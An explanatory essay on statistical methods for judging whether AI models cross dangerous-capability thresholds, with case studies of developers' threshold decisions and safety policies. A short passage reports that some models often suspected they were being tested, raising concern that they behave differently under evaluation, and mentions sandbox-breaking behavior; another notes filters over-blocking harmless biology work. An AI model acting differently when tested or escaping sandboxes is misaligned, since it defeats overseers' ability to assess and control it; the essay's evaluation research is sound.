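Statistical methods can also understate a model's capability. An early example comes from tests of long tasks that models almost never complete. If a task has five steps and a model gets through each one 30% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 400 attempts, and few evaluators can run that many.

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues proposed two ways around this problem. One, the milestone method, starts the model at each step as if it had already completed the earlier ones, then multiplies the success rates. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) showed that this method is less noisy than running the whole task. It then tested the method on ten tasks, mostly with GPT-4o, using 100 full runs of each task and 100 samples per milestone.

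When a full run counted as a success only if the model passed every milestone in order, the true success rate was outside the method's 97.5% interval for only one task. When a correct final answer was enough, the true rate was outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the method consistently underestimated the rate. Models had reached the answer by routes that skipped or reordered the milestones.

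The second method, expert best-of-N, did worse. At each step, a human expert reads the model's suggested actions, from most to least probable, and picks the first one that would help. If that is suggestion number i, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/[i(i + 1)]. This halves the estimate even when the first suggestion helps, so a model whose first suggestion helps at all ten steps of a task would get an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024.

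The milestone method reduced noise but added understatement of capability, which can do more harm than good when the aim is to avoid misses. Later work has clarified what conclusions milestone tests can support. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what a model's failure in every attempt at every milestone implies about an attacker who can keep trying.

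The answer depends on how much progress a failed attempt destroys. Suppose a task has k steps, each with a small success rate p, and the attacker can make B attempts at single steps. The chance of completing the task is roughly:

- B × pᵏ if every failure sends the attacker back to the start
- (B × p)ᵏ / k! if the attacker keeps all earlier progress

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with four milestones and ten failed attempts at each. If each failure sends the attacker back to the start, these results support 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the task in 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the attacker keeps earlier progress, the same results support that limit for only 10 attempts.

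Both results assume that the task has no other route, which Højmark and colleagues found to be false for many real tasks. They also assume that a model never does better in real use than it did from the prepared starting points, whatever has happened earlier in the attack. The milestone test can't check this second assumption. For example, success at every step might depend entirely on one hidden factor, such as whether the model finds the right general approach. If it finds that approach 10% of the time, it could complete a two-step task 10% of the time, but multiplying the two success rates would give 1%.

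### Building a safety margin

A safety margin is the distance below the threshold that a score must keep before evaluators clear the model. It has one part for understatement and one for noise:

margin = allowance for understatement + multiplier × standard error

Suppose evaluators allow 3 points for understatement. The short test has a standard error of 5 points, and 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard errors below the mean. The margin is therefore 3 + 1.645 × 5, or about 11.2 points. With a threshold of 60, evaluators clear a model only if it scores below about 48.8. If the allowance is right, a model exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of being cleared, and a more dangerous model has a smaller chance.

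This protection causes many false alarms. A typical model at 50 would fail to clear 36% of the time if the test really understates its capability by 3 points, and 60% of the time if the test doesn't understate it at all.

More testing shrinks only the second part of the margin. On the long test, with a standard error of 2.5, the cut-off rises to 52.9. With unlimited testing it would rise only to 57, because the allowance of 3 remains.

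The allowance is also uncertain, and repeating the test can't reduce that error. If the understatement has a standard deviation of 2 around its average of 3, the combined standard error on the short test is √(25 + 4), or about 5.4, and the cut-off falls slightly to 48.1. The effect is larger with more testing, and an unlimited test would have a cut-off of 53.7 instead of 57. Past a certain point, evaluators gain more by studying how much the test understates capability than by adding tasks.

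Engineers use a similar margin called a guard band. JCGM 106:2012, an international guide to judging whether a measured item meets its specification, uses the term for the gap between the limit on an item's true value and the limit on its measured value. A common width is two standard uncertainties, which would be 10 points here and give a cut-off of 50. The limit on the measured value can be stricter than the limit on the true value, as when a buyer wants to avoid faulty parts, or looser, as when police want to avoid ticketing innocent drivers.

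Metrologists, the scientists who study measurement, normally correct for known systematic errors before they apply a guard band. They can estimate these errors by measuring an object whose true value they already know. AI evaluators have few models whose true capability is known, and the amount by which tests understate capability may differ from one model to the next. Their margin therefore needs a separate allowance for understatement, which an ordinary guard band would not include.

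### Counting the same caution twice

Evaluators who already use the cost-weighted rule do not need a separate margin for noise, because the rule accounts for both the noise and the greater harm of a miss. At a loss ratio of 19, meaning that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule gives a cut-off of 58.4 on the short test. Subtracting another 1.645 standard errors would lower the cut-off to about 50.1, which is right only if a miss is about 400 times as bad as a false alarm. The evaluators would then flag almost half of all models whose true score is 50.

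The cost-weighted rule assumes that the test's errors average zero, so evaluators need a separate allowance for understated capability. If scores are 3 points too low on average, evaluators should subtract 3 from the cut-off, lowering it from 58.4 to 55.4.

Evaluators may also need to correct the prior. If they centered it on 50 because earlier models scored about 50 on the same kind of test, those scores were probably too low as well, and the center should be 53. The cut-off then falls to about 52.4. Evaluators who correct only the new score make half of the necessary correction.

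The way evaluators define a model's level can also contain a hidden margin. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* recommends plotting a model's success rate against task difficulty and defining its level as the difficulty where the curve crosses a preset rate, such as 10%. In the Rasch model, tasks that an AI completes 10% of the time are 2.2 units harder than tasks it completes half the time. A preset rate of 10% makes sense if attackers can retry, but adding a further margin for retries would count them twice. Similarly, if developers already act at an alert level set below the danger threshold to allow for noise, adding a further margin for noise would count it twice.

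Evaluators can avoid this kind of mistake by writing down what each adjustment is for. If two adjustments have the same purpose, evaluators should remove one.

### What lower noise buys

Halving the noise helps some decision rules much more than others. The table shows the miss rate for the model at 62, assuming no understatement.

| Rule | Short test (noise 5) | Long test (noise 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
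| Raw score against 60 | 34% | 21% |
| Posterior mean against 60 | 95% | 58% |
| Cost-weighted rule, loss ratio 19 | 23% | 5% |

Under the posterior-mean rule, the long test reduces shrinkage, so the score needed to flag a model falls from 70 to 62.5. That is still above 62, so evaluators using this rule still miss the model more than half the time. Under the cost-weighted rule, the cut-off falls only from 58.4 to 57.9, but the model's scores cluster more tightly around 62 and rarely fall below the cut-off.

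The cost-weighted rule also produces fewer false alarms on the long test. Among 10,000 models, misses fall from 58 to about 20 and false alarms from 1,013 to about 580. If a miss counts as 19 false alarms, the total loss falls from the equivalent of about 2,100 false alarms to about 960. That saves a little over a tenth of a false alarm per model. If a false alarm costs $10 million, as in the earlier illustration, the extra tasks are worth up to about $1.2 million per model.

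Most of that benefit comes from models that score close to the cut-off, so evaluators can get most of it for less money by extending the test only for those models. A model that scores 40 on the short test has almost no chance of being above 60, so more testing would be wasted on it unless evaluators suspect that its score greatly understates its capability.

Reducing noise helps much less when evaluators ignore understatement. If the test understates the model at 62 by 3 points and they don't correct for it, the long test lowers the cost-weighted rule's miss rate only from 45% to 33%. If they lower the cut-off by 3 points, the long test again reduces the miss rate from 23% to 5%.

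### Tests aimed at the threshold

Evaluators can also reduce noise near the threshold by choosing tasks that better separate models just above it from those just below it. Tasks that every model passes or every model fails don't help with this.

Item response theory gives a measure of how useful a task, or item, is at each level of ability. The two-parameter model extends the Rasch model with a discrimination, a, which determines how sharply the success rate rises with ability:

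p = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − d)])

As before, θ is ability and d is the item's difficulty. The success rate p changes with ability at a rate of a × p(1 − p), and a single pass or fail has a variance of p(1 − p). The item's information is the square of the first divided by the second:

information = a²p(1 − p)

An item's information is largest when p, the model's probability of passing it, is one half. If the items are independent, their information adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is approximately one divided by the square root of the total information. The next table gives the standard error after ten items for a model exactly at the threshold.

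| Items harder than the threshold by | Chance of passing each item (a = 1) | Standard error (a = 1) | Standard error (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 50% | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 1 unit | 27% | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 2 units | 12% | 0.98 | 1.2 |
| 3 units | 5% | 1.5 | 3.2 |

When the discrimination a is 1, evaluators would need about 55 items set three units above or below the threshold to learn as much as they could from ten set at the threshold. Higher discrimination makes items close to the threshold more informative but makes items far from it less informative.

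Item difficulty also determines how reassuring a run of failures is. A model at the threshold would fail all ten items set at its level about 0.1% of the time, so ten failures are strong evidence that a model is below the threshold. It would fail all ten items set three units higher about 62% of the time, so those failures would be very weak evidence.

Tests can also be too easy for very capable models. In AISI's narrow cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 almost always succeeded at the longest tasks, which would take a person up to 12 hours. AISI had no tasks hard enough to show where the models would start to fail, so the upper ends of its error bars were very high. If a danger threshold were well above 12 hours, these tests could not show whether either model had reached it.

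Gekker and colleagues recommend testing both at the critical level and within a margin of it. Tests somewhat below the threshold show how quickly models are approaching it, which evaluators would not learn from a test that every current model fails. They also suggest building checkpoints into long tasks, so that evaluators can see how far a model got even when it fails.

To choose test items at the threshold, evaluators need to know how hard the items are. They usually estimate this from the results of many models. But if few existing models are near the threshold, there is little data on the items that matter most, and evaluators have to rely instead on expert judgment or how long a task takes a person.

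### Adaptive tests

An adaptive test chooses each item based on the model's earlier answers. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, using eight benchmarks with 5,255 items and up to 192 language models. The benchmarks measure safety behavior, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones and tells the truth. They don't measure dangerous capability, so the results are evidence about the testing method but not about how near any model is to a danger threshold.

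The researchers repeatedly split the models at random, using three quarters to estimate the items' properties and the rest to test the method. After each answer, the adaptive test picked the item that would be most informative at its current estimate of the model's ability. With about ten items, it estimated a model's full score on three of the benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items did. This cost 97% to 99% less than running those benchmarks in full.

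The adaptive test's advantage over random selection shrank as the tests got longer. At 25 items, the adaptive test had 4% to 21% less error, and at 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. The advantage lasted longer for a score combining all eight benchmarks, where random selection needed about 55 items to match the accuracy the adaptive test reached with 25.

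Selecting items also brings back the winner's curse, because some items look highly discriminating only by luck. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues divided the models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half and checked them in the other. On one benchmark, the items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination, compared with 68% when the researchers first used priors to shrink the estimates. Here shrinkage improves the test and does not directly make any model look safer.

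A short adaptive test still pulls ability estimates toward the average. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, which carries as much information as four items with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty that exactly matches the model's ability. After ten such items, the estimate would be only about 71% as far from the average as the model's true ability.

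Evaluators who only need to know whether a model has crossed the threshold can pick the test items that are most informative at the threshold, instead of at the model's estimated ability. That way they don't use items to measure exactly how weak a weak model is. But Gekker and colleagues warn that changing the tests in response to a model's performance can make the results inconsistent or unreliable.

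### Stopping when the estimate is good enough

Another way to save effort is to keep all the items but stop testing once the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from AISI that does this. It updates a hierarchical Bayesian model as results arrive and stops when the credible interval is narrower than a chosen width. The credible interval is a range that contains the true success rate with a stated posterior probability, which is 97% by default.

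Unlike an ordinary p-value, a posterior stays valid no matter how often evaluators check it, because it depends only on the prior and the data. If they stop testing and clear a model once its probability of danger falls below 5%, fewer than 5% of the models they clear will be dangerous. But this guarantee is an average over the prior, so it fails if the prior is wrong, and it doesn't limit the miss rate for models just above the threshold.

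Pilditch tested the software in nine settings, combining three types of scoring with low, medium and high performance. Each full test had about 200 items with ten attempts at each. Every test ran to the end while the software recorded when it would have stopped, so Pilditch could compare the shortened and full results. Stopping early would have removed 57% to 97% of the attempts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score changed by 0.006 and the largest change was 0.022.

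The savings were smaller for pass/fail tests, at 59% to 84%, because each result carries less information than a graded score. Many dangerous-capability tests also have far fewer than 2,000 attempts, so there are fewer to cut.

A long run of failures quickly produces a narrow interval near zero, so testing could stop before it finds the rare success that evaluators may be looking for. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the software multiplies the interval's width by five before deciding whether to stop. The main experiment didn't test this safeguard, because the weakest model still succeeded about 5% of the time. Pilditch examined it separately.

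The intervals can also be too narrow. In a simulation with moderate differences between items, intervals meant to contain the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to limited data and warns that shrinkage can make the problem worse near 0% or 100%. An evaluator who clears a model as soon as the whole interval falls below the threshold could therefore miss dangerous models more often than the stated probability suggests.

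Early stopping also gives the prior more influence on the estimate. Pilditch suggests that evaluators retesting a model on a familiar benchmark can center the prior on the model's known performance, which may let them stop sooner. Doing the same for a new, stronger model would bring back the problem of outdated priors, with less data to correct them. With the default prior width, Pilditch expects a wrong center to lose most of its influence after about 10 to 20 items when performance is moderate.

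A decision about danger depends more on where the interval lies relative to the threshold than on how wide it is. In the main experiment, the software stopped once the interval was less than 5 percentage points wide. An interval from 1% to 4% would meet that standard but wouldn't show whether a model was above a threshold of 2%. If the threshold were 25%, evaluators could safely stop with a much wider interval, as long as all of it was well below 25%. A rule like Wald's test, which stops when the evidence favors one side of the threshold strongly enough, concentrates testing where more evidence could change the decision.

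## How developers have decided when the evidence was unclear

Developers often have to decide what to do with a model before testing has settled which side of the threshold it is on. Their decisions still reveal something about how they weigh the two errors. Under the cost-weighted rule, evaluators flag a model when p, its probability of being above the threshold, is at least 1/(1 + L), where L is the loss ratio. Working backward from a decision:

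- flagging a model at probability p implies a loss ratio of at least (1 − p)/p
- clearing a model at probability p implies a loss ratio of at most (1 − p)/p

If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has crossed the threshold and adds safeguards, it is acting as if a miss were at least nine times as bad as a false alarm. If it clears the model instead, it is acting as if a miss were at most nine times as bad. Developers rarely publish this probability, so outsiders have to estimate it from the test results.

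### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), without having established that the model needed them. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 had done clearly better on key tests than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, so Anthropic "could not rule out" the need for ASL-3.

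The most direct evidence came from a trial in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the model's test results. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% for the control group, 63% for the group with Opus 4, and 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time. Anthropic divided each Claude group's average by the control group's to get the "uplift", which was 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4.

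In its threat analysis, Anthropic concluded that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that an uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's estimated uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it close enough to that threshold that it couldn't rule out ASL-3.

A rough calculation shows why that was reasonable. Anthropic reported the averages as 25% ± 13%, 63% ± 13% and 42% ± 11%. If the ± figures are standard deviations among about nine participants, each average has a standard error of about 4 points. If they are already standard errors, the trial was much less precise. The next table covers both possibilities. Its calculations assume that the logarithm of the uplift is normally distributed and give no weight to prior expectations.

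| | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed uplift | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| 95% upper bound, if ± is a standard deviation | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Chance of an uplift above 2.8, if ± is a standard deviation | 29% | 0.5% |
| 95% upper bound, if ± is a standard error | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| Chance of an uplift above 2.8, if ± is a standard error | 43% | 20% |

If the ± figures are standard deviations, the trial rules out an uplift of 2.8 for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4. That matches Anthropic's decision to release Sonnet 4 without ASL-3. Flagging one model and clearing the other would imply a loss ratio between about 2 and 200. If the figures are standard errors, the trial couldn't rule out an uplift of 2.8 for either model, and the implied loss ratio is between about 1.3 and 4.

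These ranges assume that danger begins at an uplift of 2.8. If it begins at 3.7, roughly midway between the two marks, Opus 4 was less likely to be dangerous, so flagging it was more cautious. The minimum loss ratio would be about 47 under the standard-deviation reading and 3 under the other reading. Anthropic also tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the one it released, so the measured uplift for Sonnet 4 may be too low.

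The marks are also hard to interpret. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that five times the control group's 25% is 125%. If scores can't exceed 100%, no model could have reached the upper mark in this trial. The result depends heavily on the control group's average score. If it had been 22% instead of 25%, Opus 4's uplift would have been 2.86, above the lower mark.

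Other tests gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out danger and a score above 80% as a sign that the model had reached the threshold. Opus 4 got 83% on one and 72% on the other, with five attempts at each. But on 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on only 17, short of the 27 Anthropic had set as the threshold and one fewer than Sonnet 3.7. Every participant in the uplift trial also made critical errors.

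Sonnet 4's virology scores were 55% and 64%, in the middle zone where Anthropic's rules called for further evaluation. The company cleared it based on other evidence, including red-teaming in which experts found it similar to Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic therefore used overall judgment to decide about both models instead of relying on any single cut-off.

Ho and Berg concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in its caution about Opus 4. They thought existing tests made it plausible that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but did not provide strong evidence of it. A low score on a biology benchmark is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is hard to interpret because benchmarks leave out much of the practical work.

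### "Cannot rule out" as a trigger

Anthropic's policy at the time put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the stronger standard applied if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi recommend the same reversal of the burden of proof for significance tests.

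This rule gives developers a reason to test thoroughly, because they can't clear the model with a brief test. Comparing shrunken estimates with the threshold gives them a reason to test less.

The phrase "cannot rule out" has no fixed meaning until someone attaches a probability of danger to it, such as 5% or 1%. Without a number, a developer can require stronger evidence for one model than for the next, and outsiders can't easily tell.

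OpenAI has also acted before it was sure. As a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology in July 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level in cybersecurity, and on September 1 it placed the model at that level.

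*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) defines these levels for cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

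A false alarm is much more harmful at Critical than at High, because it commits OpenAI to halting development instead of only adding safeguards. Suppose halting development unnecessarily is ten times as harmful as adding unnecessary safeguards. If OpenAI required the same probability that a model had crossed the threshold before acting at either level, it would be treating a miss at Critical as at least ten times as harmful as a miss at High.

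Google handles uncertainty with its alert thresholds, which prompt action before a model reaches the danger level. In the running example, where danger starts at 60, suppose evaluators set an alert at 55. A model that scores 55 on the short test has a 1.7% chance of being above 60, so acting on that alert implies a loss ratio of at least 58. On the long test, the chance falls to about 0.4% and the implied ratio rises to about 270. If the 5-point gap were meant only to cover noise, evaluators should narrow it as their tests improve. A gap that allows for capabilities to grow between assessments should change only if the pace of progress changes.

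### When quick tests stop being informative

Acting whenever danger can't be ruled out is useful only if tests can still rule it out for some models. By early 2026, Anthropic's quick biology tests could no longer do that. Its models passed most of them, which did not show that the risk was high but left the company without a strong argument that it was low.

Anthropic called unclear evidence about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold a "zone of ambiguity" when it introduced a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The company had supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished.

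Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other developers to act too. It found that its own uncertainty weakened its case to outsiders, which is a drawback of acting early. In the running example, only about one flagged model in seven is dangerous at a loss ratio of 19. Those odds can justify cheap safeguards on one company's model, but they are less likely to persuade a government to restrict an industry.

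Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower, CB-1, concerns helping people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. The higher, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists, from designing the weapon to deploying it.

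In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 should count as having CB-1 capabilities but had not reached CB-2. In the release's system card, *Claude Fable 5*, the company called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

If Anthropic had privately put the chance that Mythos 5 was above CB-2 at 20%, clearing the model would imply a loss ratio of at most 4. At 5%, the limit would be 19. But Anthropic introduced protections against both kinds of weapon anyway, so these limits apply only to any further measures a CB-2 finding would have brought. An intermediate response like this can be sensible when the evidence is unclear, but outsiders will find it hard to predict unless the developer has said beforehand what would prompt it.

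Anthropic had changed the wording of CB-2 two weeks before this decision. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the older version focused on assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The newer one focuses on whether the model can replace a leading specialist. Anthropic described the change as a clarification, but the new wording seems harder to meet. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers arguably comes closer to meeting the old wording than the new.

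In July, Anthropic likewise concluded that Claude Opus 5 had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of a later model, found that most of the case for placing that model below CB-2 rested on exercises with people. In those exercises, the model had failed to show good strategic judgment, come up with expert-level ideas or give well-calibrated technical advice. Such exercises are more realistic than a multiple-choice test, but they are slow to run and their results depend on who the participants and graders are.

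Anthropic decided in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi agreed with the decision but asked what result would have changed it. Graders had estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would take people 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no participant's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a stated cut-off, each model can look like a modest improvement on the last, and the developer may never reach a point where it has to act. Anthropic had warned in the Opus 4 system card that gradual changes could hide the crossing of a threshold.

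Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic said this made their behavior in real use harder to predict. It could also make a model's failure on a dangerous-capability test less reassuring, if the model performs differently when it recognizes a test.

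### An estimate just below the line

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a number, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, but the number has not prevented disagreement. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold.

Thezvi objected, citing an estimate METR had published a few days earlier that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If the threshold is a factor of 2 on the same scale, and 3 is the top of a one-sided 95% range, the chance of being above the threshold is about 43%. Treating the threshold as not met then implies that a miss is at most 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

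The comparison may be unfair to Anthropic. METR's estimate was for a later internal model, though thezvi considered it reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in ability. METR may also have measured something different. According to Anthropic's policy, doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress, because progress also depends on other things.

Still, the burden of proof differs from the one Anthropic applied to Opus 4. The 2025 policy required stronger safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. The 2026 policy treats the threshold for automated research as met "if we determine" that certain conditions hold. When the evidence is unclear, the older wording leads to false alarms and the newer wording to misses, and this difference matters more for the decision than whether the threshold is 2 or 2.2.

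### What precaution has cost

The case for acting on weak evidence is strongest when safeguards are inexpensive and easy to remove. Anthropic said in 2026 that it had implemented ASL-3 at a reasonable cost. It had earlier described the extra computing for the new filters as moderate, and had kept the option of removing the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. A false alarm does less harm if it lasts a few months than if it is permanent, but a developer can't undo a miss once someone has stolen the model.

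Users bear part of the burden when the filters block harmless requests. Fable's filters stop most biology research tasks and pass them to a less capable model. In August 2026, Anthropic cut biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce such mistakes, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust.

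If that is right, more precise filters strengthen the case for flagging models early. Halving the loss from a false alarm doubles the loss ratio. A ratio of 19, for example, becomes 38, and the probability at which evaluators should flag a model falls from 5% to 2.6%.

Weak safeguards have the opposite effect. In the decision rule, the loss from a miss is the harm that safeguards would have prevented, so if they prevent only half of it, a loss ratio of 19 falls to 9.5 and the cut-off rises to about 9.5%. Fixing the safeguards is usually better than raising the cut-off. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap of this kind. Anthropic disclosed that for about 11 months its filters for biological weapons had not covered 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded its own verdict from February. Even when evaluators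 correctly flag a model, some of its users may lack the safeguards that flagging was supposed to bring.

Delaying a model hurts the developer far more than filtering it does. In late November 2026, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay a precaution and said no safety incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. The company wanted time to improve its protection against theft and its standards for how models should behave. It didn't tie the decision to a test score, so we have no probability from which to calculate a loss ratio.

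### A shared trigger for cyberattacks

Companies also define danger differently, so the same test result can trigger safeguards at one company but not another. Anterola and colleagues found that Google's cybersecurity threshold depends on the additional harm expected from a model, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. Anthropic's 2026 policy has no cybersecurity threshold.

They propose a minimum standard for all three, based on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack. A company would have to add safeguards once a model's completion rate, measured with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, was distinguishable from zero. The lower end of an exact confidence interval would have to be above zero, to avoid reacting to a single lucky result.

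That requirement doesn't work as intended, because a single success always puts the lower end of an exact confidence interval above zero. With one success in ten attempts, the lower end is about 0.25%. The rule therefore amounts to flagging a model after any success, which is defensible if completing the attack even once is dangerous.

The rule's greater weakness is that it doesn't limit misses. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 60% chance of failing all 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues want companies to fix the number of attempts beforehand, but the number matters as much as the rule. They also list success rates below 5% for models that failed all of their 10 or 15 attempts. Failing all 10 rules out only rates above 26%, and failing all 15 rules out only rates above 18%.

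For Claude Mythos Preview, they treat a success rate of 6 in 10 as an update of the earlier 3 in 10, but those results came from different saved versions of the model. For GPT-5.5, they take a figure of 2 in 10 from OpenAI's system card. All three results would trigger their rule.

Anterola and colleagues also try to estimate the cost of a miss, which few developers have done in public. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm from each success, then subtract the harm expected without AI. Under their central assumptions, keeping the extra harm from a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year would require cutting attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them. That implies a public release would cause about $67 billion of extra harm a year.

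If wrongly restricting a safe model cost $1 billion, the loss ratio would be about 67, and developers should flag a model once the probability that it has crossed the danger threshold reaches 1.5%. These figures are very rough. The ratio scales with an estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and that range alone moves the ratio between about 13 and 133. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the other inputs themselves and describe them as illustrative. Their proposed trigger does not depend on the dollar estimates.

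### Who checks the decision

In nearly all these cases, the developer judged its own model. Developers also differ widely in how much testing they report, and one that runs fewer tests has fewer awkward results to explain. Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations by Anthropic for Opus 4 and four by OpenAI for its o3 and o4-mini models, but found none published by xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for Anthropic and none for six other developers, although Ho and Berg mention an earlier one for Meta's Llama 3.

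Written policies limit this discretion less than one might expect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

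Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification.

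The scores reflect what companies had promised, not what they did, and a careful company may have a vague policy. The researchers also took their criteria from a framework that one of them had helped to develop. Their review came before Anthropic's 2026 policy, which added published risk reports and outside review in some circumstances but gave up some firm commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about that change, predicts that it will upset some people and points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy.

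European rules call for more rigor but let developers choose the numbers. Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. Their evaluations should be scientifically rigorous and reproducible. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they should also include a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, improvements after testing and safeguards that work less well than expected. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be, so two companies could both follow it and act at very different probabilities.

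California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. It is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise to act "as appropriate" than a promise to act at a 5% probability of danger.
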